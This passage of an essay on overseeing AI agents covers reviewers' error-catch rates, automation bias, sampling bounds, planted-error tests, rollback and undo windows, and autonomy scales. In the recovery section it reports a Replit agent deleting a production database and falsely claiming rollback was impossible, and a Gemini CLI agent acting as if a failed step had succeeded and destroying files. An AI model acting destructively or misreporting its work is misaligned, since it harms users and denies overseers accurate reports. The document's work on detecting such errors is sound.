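Panko gives a similar average of 60% across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants, but the rate depends heavily on the error. In one set of 14 errors, fewer than 10% of people found the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially easy to miss because the spreadsheet contains no wrong number to notice.

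Formal inspections can find more defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites an IBM system in which inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, while unit tests found 8. Inspection accounted for 82% of all the defects found, a figure that excludes any that were never discovered. The paper also cites work by Porter and colleagues, in which reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, and changes to the procedure made almost no difference.

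### Programmers who check an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and code that passed the checks but contained a silent defect in two. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality.

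Participants repaired 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where it remained. Some of the extra time went into the repair, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of reading would have exposed the other defects. In 79% of the tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

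In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up a member's charges, but the function ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should then have been zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but often only by rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In another five, they had the evidence on screen but did not recognise what it meant, and in the remaining four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

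Experience in Python helped. Beginners repaired 17% of the defects and advanced programmers repaired 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants also did better in the second half of the session (51%, compared with 28% in the first half), after they had seen which of their first three solutions were wrong. A visible failure may have a similar but brief effect. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

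### The effect of a reassuring summary

Most people who delegate a task first read the agent's summary of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better summary helps people find mistakes. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers from an agent that searches the web. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a browser and took just under four minutes per answer.

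The reviewers saw the agent's usual log and screenshots for four of the answers. For the others, they also saw a short summary, a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, all linked to the relevant evidence. If the agent's log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist still showed a green tick.

The published percentages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display saved them about 40 seconds on the errors they found. It also raised their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. There were only 11 such answers per display, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

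An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests why a summary can mislead. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw the requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between displays. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread one price. In six runs of a task comparing the cost of aquarium tickets, the agent could not find the child price and guessed it. Only three of the six participants noticed.

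A summary is more useful to a reviewer if it lists what the agent assumed and what it failed to find, but the reviewer still needs to look at the actual records. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

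Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

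When someone reviews an agent's work, the finished work acts as the suggestion. A clerk who starts with the agent's entry sees a printer repair recorded as "office equipment" and may look for reasons why it belongs there. If the clerk reads the supplier's invoice and writes down which account the repair belongs in before opening the entry, the clerk can see whether the agent chose a different one. This takes longer, and none of these studies tested it on agents' records.

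### When errors are rare

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same pattern in breast cancer screening, where radiologists missed cancers in routine work that they found when half of the cases were cancers.

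According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely see a target look at fewer objects and decide sooner that no target is there. A momentary lapse of attention cannot fully explain this, because the image stays in view until they move on. Code and database records stay in view too, but judging whether an entry is in the right account differs from spotting a shape, so the effect may be weaker or stronger when people review code and records.

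Errors were far more frequent in the experiments with agents than they normally are in an office. A third of the tasks had silent defects in one study, and half of the answers were wrong in the other. A clerk who sees one wrong record in 200 will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than those participants did.

It is hard to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, which included making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one attempt, which mixed in short periods with many targets and immediate feedback, increased the detection of rare targets. It also caused more false alarms.

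### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, developers submitted 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, 2.09 times the early 2025 baseline of 21.2.

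The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people who reviewed code grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |

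If the 89% and the volume figure use the same baseline, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11).

Yet the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

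That conclusion is fair, but these rates do not measure how many errors the reviewers caught. A careless reviewer merges at least as many changes as a careful one, and people revert a change only after someone notices that it is wrong. Two weeks is also short when more than four in ten recorded kernel bugs take over a year to fix. The rates could have stayed flat because AI-written code had fewer errors, because the AI reviewers caught more of them, or because the errors were still hidden.

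A reviewer who approves a pull request without commenting may still have read the code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than similar ones and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, which suggests that reviewers gave at least some of them real attention.

Data from other projects are hard to interpret for the same reason. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, but it notes that maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell in data from 224 organisations, whether or not AI wrote the code.

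### What 300 clean records prove

A company that cannot review everything can review a random sample thoroughly. Suppose a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds no error. If each record is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.*

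If the true error rate were above 1%, a sample of 300 records would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors. This 1% bound hardly depends on whether the agent processed 10,000 records or a million. Finding one error in the sample would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

This assumes that the clerk recognises every error. If reviewers catch only 60%, a record reveals an error with probability 0.6*p*, and the bound becomes

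*1.0% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7%.*

To get back to 1%, they would have to check about 500 records.

A bound of 1.7% may still be too loose. In the earlier example, an agent processed 8,400 records in three weeks and got 0.5% of them wrong. A sample of 300 would contain at least one of the 42 wrong records about 78% of the time, but reviewers would notice one only about 60% of the time. At four minutes per record, reviewing the sample would take 20 hours, compared with 560 hours for all 8,400.

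Spreading the sample over time shortens the detection delay more for frequent errors than for rare ones. If a clerk checks 15 records every working day and catches 60% of the errors in them, an error rate of 0.5% goes unnoticed for about 22 working days on average. If a faulty update raises the rate to 5%, the average delay falls to about three working days.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

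The 60% catch rate in this calculation comes from other people's experiments. A company can measure its own rate by planting known errors among the records it sends for review. If it plants 50 and the reviewers find 30, their catch rate is 60%, with an uncertainty range of about 46% to 72%. At a catch rate of 46%, the upper bound on the error rate rises to 2.2% for a sample of 300 in which reviewers find no errors.

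Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If the same reviewers find 12 real errors, the material probably contained about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20, so about eight are still there.

Both estimates work only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* warns that choosing which errors to plant is extremely difficult and requires knowing which errors occur, how often, and how visible they are. If reviewers catch 80% of typing errors and 40% of omissions, a test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 60%. But if four in five real errors are omissions, the true rate is 48%. The company should therefore plant copies of errors its agent has made, including any that were found late.

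If a tenth of the records in a test contain planted errors, reviewers may become more alert than usual, and the test will overestimate their catch rate. Planting a few errors every week gives a more realistic figure than running one large test a year, but it may not make reviewers better at finding errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

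Someone other than the reviewers has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before the company pays an invoice or sends a letter. It is safest to plant the errors in a copy of the records.

### Errors that a random sample misses

An agent with a low error rate can still make one very expensive error. Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 supplier payments, and one payment of more than €50,000 would go to the wrong bank account. A random sample of 300 payments has a 3% chance of including it. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the sample, they have a 1.8% chance of stopping that payment.

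With the same amount of work, they could check all 100 large payments and a random 200 of the others. This would raise the chance of stopping the wrong payment to 60%, but loosen the bound for the smaller payments from 1.7% to about 2.5%. A second reviewer would raise the 60% to 84% if the two reviewers' oversights were unrelated, and to less if they tend to miss the same errors.

Because the amount is only one sign of risk, the company might also check every change of bank details, every action it cannot undo, and the first entries made by a new version of the agent. It should calculate the error rate separately for each group, because records chosen for their risk do not represent the rest.

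A sample of the agent's records also cannot include a record the agent failed to create. To find a skipped invoice, the clerk has to start from the invoices that arrived and look for each one in the accounts.

### How well AI reviewers do

Companies increasingly ask a second AI model to review the first one's work, since it can read every change for a few cents. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how many errors such reviewers catch in 90 agent-written Django patches, all of which had passed the original SWE-bench tests. They classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, based mainly on the stronger SWE-ABS tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the code and run their own tests. The table shows six of the nine combinations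 of model and effort setting.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches stopped | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 33% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 53% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 55% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, high | 51% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 22% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku, high | 49% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong, a review by Opus at medium effort would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%, and about two thirds of its rejections would be justified. If one patch in a hundred is wrong, fewer than a tenth of its rejections would be justified.

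Some of the accepted patches may have been correct. An AI model rechecked the labels and judged that, for 32 of the 55, the task description did not require what the failing test checked. No person confirmed these judgments. Two of the three researchers also work at Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers of this kind.

Agents that check their own work show a similar pattern. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents almost always tested their solutions. When a test indicated an error, the solution was wrong about 93% of the time, but many wrong solutions also passed their tests. A supervisor should therefore take an AI reviewer's warning seriously and give much less weight to its approval.

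### Mistakes that author and reviewer share

A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the author. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with small Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude, reviewing code from its own model family, found all five textbook bugs in every run. It was far less consistent on bugs that only a specialist would recognise. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. All five of Claude's reviews criticised an assumption about sorting instead and declared the function correct.

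Adding models from other families did not solve the problem, as detection still ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. These percentages are very rough because each experiment used only five functions, but they fit the explanation that a reviewer can't check code against a rule it doesn't know. A company that wants an AI model to check its delivery fees should give it the delivery rules as well as the code.

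Memory can be another shared source of error. Shen and colleagues found that Opus often seemed to have memorized Django's official fix during training. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches when this memory seemed decisive and 46% otherwise, although differences in patch difficulty could also explain the gap.

The instruction to "check this work" may also be too vague. In 44 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a verification step went wrong, and the original errors fell into five kinds. For example, a reviewer who looks only for invented facts will miss a misunderstanding of the task, which can be found only by comparing the work with the user's original request.

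People and AI reviewers can also influence each other. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment with 29 developers. Those who received a ChatGPT review considered most of its points valid, but they found significantly more problems only among the least serious ones. One developer surveyed in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would assume the bot had already reported everything.

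That assumption could cancel much of the benefit. Suppose a human reviewer catches 60 of 100 wrong changes and an AI reviewer catches 50. If they miss errors independently, 20 get past both. If the AI catches only errors the person would have caught anyway, 40 get past. If the person relaxes and catches only 40%, then 30 get past even if the two still miss errors independently. A company can find out which case applies by planting errors, showing the person the AI review for only half of them, and recording which ones each reviewer catches.

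## What an autonomy scale could require when errors surface late

Tests, reconciliation, canary releases and human review can all reveal an agent's error, but some take minutes and others take months. Autonomy scales seldom specify when these checks must run. J3016 can leave this out because an attentive driver gets constant feedback from the road. A scale for software agents that borrows J3016's structure must replace J3016's signals and fallback with something that works before an error becomes permanent.

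### Counterparts for J3016's signals and fallback

A blown tyre is an **evident failure** because the driver feels it. The closest counterpart in agent work is a difference that an external check reports, such as a supplier's account number that does not match the supplier's letter. The check has to be external because the agent's own report may repeat the mistake. A driver feels a blown tyre whenever it happens, but a check runs only when scheduled and finds only the kinds of error it looks for. A check can also stop running without anyone noticing, so it should send a message every day, even if only to report that it compared 60 payments and found no differences.

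An alert from that check to a named person can serve as the **request to intervene**. A level 3 car keeps driving while the user takes over, but an agent that keeps working after an alert may repeat the error, so the alert should also pause that kind of work. A driver who takes over steers the car from where it is, but a clerk alerted to a three-week-old payment also has to find every similar payment made since. The clerk needs the audit trail to find them and the authority to reverse what the agent did.

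The minimal risk condition, such as parking on the shoulder, is the hardest part of a driving scale to match in software, because a stopped agent leaves its wrong records in use. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual book that reports no measurements, Goujon (2026) proposes rollback to a stable state for this role, which is closer to what an office needs. A driver can stop safely without knowing when the brake began to fail, but someone restoring a database has to choose a state from before the first error. If the error began three weeks ago, last night's backup contains it.

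### Four ways to recover

**Version rollback** replaces a program, a file or an agent's instructions with an earlier version. It works well for code because version control keeps every earlier state. It does not correct the data that the faulty version wrote.

**Point-in-time restore** does this for a database. The database software keeps periodic backups and a log of every change made after each one. To return to 10:14 on 3 March, it loads the last backup before that moment and repeats the logged changes up to 10:14. The restore removes all later changes, including the correct ones. In the earlier example, an agent processed 8,400 records in three weeks and got 42 wrong, so a restore to the first day would remove 8,358 correct results along with the 42 errors. It is usually better to restore the old state to a separate copy, look up the affected records there and correct only those in the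 live database.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this problem on small text files. When a second person had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text and erased the later work. A program that compared all three versions kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added to it later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so someone who checked only for that match would have called the recovery a success.

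A **compensating transaction** leaves the wrong action in the history and adds a new one to offset it, such as a refund after a wrong charge. *Revisable by Design* (2026) links this to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. In a saga, programmers divide a long job into steps and give each step a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

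The order in which steps are undone matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If a shop cancels a stock reservation after it has shipped the goods, its records will show stock it no longer has. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, therefore block any compensation that would remove something a later step depends on. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents active at the same time.

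Some effects remain after a compensating action, such as when a customer has read a wrong notice before the correction arrives. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback window that shows which steps the software would reverse and marks the effects it cannot reverse. This is a sensible precaution because people may otherwise assume that a button labelled "undo" reverses everything.

**Holding an action** until the checks finish avoids the need to undo it. In Mnemosyne, Chang and Geng's system, a language model can only propose changes. A fixed program checks each proposal against a set of rules, and effects on the outside world wait in a queue until the program has accepted and recorded the change. In one example, a flight delay forces an agent to replan a family's Thanksgiving journeys. The new plan uses quiet-road driving times during rush hour and drops Grandma's pickup. The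 program rejects both mistakes because its rules cover travel times and existing commitments. Chang and Geng do not claim that the system detects hazards missing from the rules. In their tests, the system could process 5.2–6.6% fewer changes with the checks in place.

Rollback, restore and compensation begin only after a person or system has detected the error. According to the summary in *POLAR* (2026), the agent system SagaLLM runs compensating actions when a step fails, and another system, STRATUS, keeps or reverses its changes based on a measure of severity. If an agent enters a plausible but wrong amount, no step fails, so SagaLLM's compensation would not start.

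The agent that caused the damage may also be the wrong one to repair it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how a Replit agent deleted a user's production database and then told him a rollback was impossible. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. In another case, Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder but continued as if it had succeeded. It then tried to move the user's files there one by one, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need tools outside the agent, such as read-only backups, and sometimes a person to use them.

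### When an error can still be undone

The undo window is the period during which someone can still reverse a change at acceptable cost. Recovery is possible only if

*detection delay + repair time ≤ undo window.*

Detection delay and the undo window both start when the agent makes the error. Repair time includes finding and correcting all the affected records.

This condition differs from the earlier one, which compared detection and response with the time to harm. Suppose an agent saves a wrong address at noon and the company posts a confidential letter to it at five. An employee can still correct the address a year later, but only a correction before five prevents the harm. The undo window applies only to correcting the record. A company that relies on reversibility should therefore identify exactly what it can reverse.

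Some undo windows close suddenly, such as when a company deletes old backups, a bank stops accepting recalls, or a customer reads an email. Others close gradually as people build on the wrong record and correcting it affects more and more later work.

If a company checks at fixed intervals, an error made just after one check waits until the next. The safe rule therefore uses the longest delay:

*longest gap between checks + time to complete a check + repair time ≤ undo window.*

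The average delay would hide the errors that wait longest.

### A payment that can be recalled for two days

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and the company can recall a payment within 48 hours. A recall takes four hours to arrange, so someone has to notice a wrong payment within 44 hours. The company reconciles its payments every 30 days, or 720 hours. If errors are equally likely at any time, it finds only about 6% of them (44 ÷ 720) in time to recall the money.

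| Arrangement | Longest detection delay | Wrong payments found in time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every 30 days | 720 hours | 6% |
| Check every 7 days | 168 hours | 26% |
| Check every 2 days | 48 hours | 92% |
| Check every day | 24 hours | 100% |
| Hold each payment until the daily check | 24 hours, before the money leaves | 100%, with no recall needed |

With daily checks, detection and repair take at most 28 hours, which leaves 20 hours to spare. But the checks have to run on weekends too. If the agent pays a supplier at 5 p.m. on Friday and a clerk checks the payment at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed. A company without weekend staff could hold Friday's payments until Monday.

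A hold lengthens the undo window because the company can cancel a payment until it releases the money. To keep its 30-day reconciliation and still catch every error in time, the company would have to hold each payment for about 28 days, which few suppliers would accept. Holding payments for up to a day is much easier. The payment software must also keep holding the money if the check fails to run, since an automatic release at midnight would make that failure a silent error.

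The table assumes that each check takes no time and catches every wrong payment. If a clerk catches only 60% of them, daily checks save 60% rather than 100%. The clerk also has to compare the account number with the supplier's letter, because a bank statement may match the agent's wrong entry.

Two days may be optimistic. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) classifies moving funds as irreversible and a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible. If a payment cannot be recalled, even hourly checks afterwards come too late to recover it, but a hold before it is sent still works.

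### Is software easier to undo than a crash?

One objection is that this makes agents sound more dangerous than cars, even though a company can keep every version of every file and nobody can undo a collision. The objection is largely right for work that stays inside the company. If an agent drafts internal notes and the company keeps all earlier versions for five years, a monthly check leaves ample time to restore the notes.

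The advantage shrinks once the work reaches people outside the company. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever performs the recovery must be able to write it back unaided, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first requirement, so it cannot undo the effect of a message that a customer has already read.

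Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use, from R0 (read-only) to R4 (least recoverable effects). About 62% were R0. Of the other 203, only 31 (15%) were in R1, the class that requires restoration, while 115 (57%) were in R4. These figures probably overstate the risk of ordinary use, because each label reflects the broadest thing a tool can do. The labels are also drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, his ratings matched 75 of 148 labels and were higher for 67. The study therefore gives only a rough idea of how often a simple undo is available.

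An error can go unnoticed even when every action is fully reversible. A wrong tax rate in a spreadsheet with a complete version history stays there until someone notices it. A long undo window allows less frequent checks, but people still need to make them.

The type of task can also be a misleading guide to whether an action is reversible. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent's commits as an example of reversible actions, in contrast to commands for an industrial chemical process. A commit is easy to reverse before anyone runs the code, but if the code has already sent 10,000 wrong invoices, reverting the commit doesn't correct them.

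### Scales based on the human's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At level 4, the approver steps in when the agent cannot resolve an obstacle, needs a password or needs permission for a consequential action. At level 5, the observer can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

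These roles make it clear who can influence the agent, and they separate autonomy from ability, so a company can give a capable agent little freedom. But the approver's role depends largely on the agent recognising a problem. An agent that does not recognise a payment as wrong meets no obstacle, so it asks for approval only if someone has marked such payments as consequential. Feng and colleagues recognise part of this problem, asking how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval and how to keep users from approving everything without thought. The off-switch at level 5 stops further errors but does not repair those already made.

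Other researchers have added reversibility to these roles. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. This distinction is useful because a manager's approval does not make a payment recallable. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines Feng's levels with twelve risk dimensions, including reversibility and "temporal coupling", which covers chains of actions with possible domino effects. None of the twelve records how long an error may go unnoticed, so two agents with equally reversible actions get the same reversibility score even if one company checks its agent's work daily and the other checks once a year.

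### Criteria that include detection

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* addresses undetected errors more directly, recommending automatic monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour, flags anomalies and then stops the agent or calls a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes, how reversible its actions are and what its design allows it to do (its "affordances"), such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

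This is a better basis for supervision than the human's role alone, because it takes account of how an error will come to light. However, real-time monitoring can use only the evidence that exists while the agent is working. It can detect that an agent changed a bank account without opening the supplier's letter, but not a returned letter that will arrive in three weeks. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may miss critical failures. Its three criteria would fit delayed errors better with a fourth, the time until reliable evidence becomes available.

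### Proposals that keep the structure of J3016

Hsu and colleagues adapt J3016 into five tiers for financial agents, T0 to T4. At T3, a person takes over when the system requests help. At T4, software blocks actions outside set limits, and the agent enters a "defined and tested safe state" if it cannot continue. People learn about this afterwards. Testing a recovery is better than only planning it, because a company that rehearses one also learns how long the repair takes.

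The proposal also tests human supervision. A company assigns T2 when a person approves every material action, but if the records show that people approve almost everything automatically, the agent counts as T3. To check for this, Hsu and colleagues suggest planting wrong but harmless proposed actions and measuring how often reviewers catch them, which tests how well people detect errors, at least before an action is taken. T3 and T4 still rely mostly on the system to recognise uncertainty or a breach of its limits, but a payment to the wrong supplier can be within those limits.

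At Goujon's highest level, software must authorise every action, and the action must be reversible. This protects a company from an agent that exceeds its powers. It does little to stop a permitted payment to a wrong but valid account number unless the rules require checking the number against the supplier's letter.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) covers systems in which an AI rewrites parts of the software, such as the program that decides which data to keep in fast memory. People set the purpose and limits, and a verified older program stays ready as a fallback, which Tan compares to the minimal risk condition. An "escalation detector" must detect when the current approach has stopped working, so that gradual decline does not go unnoticed. Of the proposals that follow J3016, this one addresses delayed discovery most explicitly.

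Tan calls such detection an open problem, harder than the work it checks. It is probably easier for fast memory than for office records, because a computer can constantly measure response times but can't immediately measure whether an address is right. The fallback's guarantee also requires the switch to be reversible and leave no corrupted data behind. An agent that has already written wrong records violates that condition, even if the older program is flawless.

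Zheng and colleagues reject a single scale like J3016's because it mixes what an agent can do with what a company allows. At their third level of permission, an agent's actions must be approved, be reversible or have some other safeguard. Because any one of these is enough, the rule allows a reversible action without approval even if nobody will examine it until it can no longer be undone.

### One agent with fast and slow feedback

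Another reasonable objection to a scale designed around silent errors is that many agent errors are visible at once. Both of Vanlightly's cases were obvious soon after the damage because the files or the database were gone. In Advani's customer-service conversations, 64% of the failures did not end with a false claim of a completed action. For errors like these, an alert and a person who takes over may work much as they do at level 3. But the share of visible errors varies with the work. DS-STAR produced a normal-looking wrong result on 70% of the 580 data-analysis tasks on which it scored zero.

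One agent may do some work whose errors surface quickly and some whose errors surface late, and a single autonomy level then describes neither. Suppose an agent makes 950 code changes, whose errors tests reveal in ten minutes, and 50 supplier payments, whose errors surface after 15 days on average. Most wrong payments would surface far too late for a two-day undo window, even though the average detection delay over all 1,000 tasks is only about 18 hours.

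J3016 avoids a similar problem by assigning levels to features rather than whole cars. An agent scale could likewise grade each kind of action and allow the agent to act without a hold only where detection and repair fit within the undo window. For an imaginary company, the entries might look like this:

| Work | Check | Longest detection delay | Repair time | Undo window | May act without a hold? |
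|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change before release | Automatic tests | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day, until release | Yes |
| Supplier payment | Daily comparison with the supplier's letter | 24 hours | 4 hours | 48 hours | Yes |
| Sales analysis for the budget | Monthly comparison with the accounts | 30 days | 1 day | 10 days, until the budget meeting | No |
| Email to a customer | Complaint from the customer | Unknown | Not possible | None | No |

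The company would have to update a row whenever it changed the check or the undo window. If it stopped checking payments at weekends, the second "Yes" would become "No", even though the agent had not changed.

The first row covers only errors that the tests can reveal. A security flaw that the tests miss may stay in the code for years, so it needs its own row, with "unknown" as the detection delay. Holding the code for a day would not help, but the company can limit which data the program can reach, pay for a specialist review before release, or knowingly accept the remaining risk.
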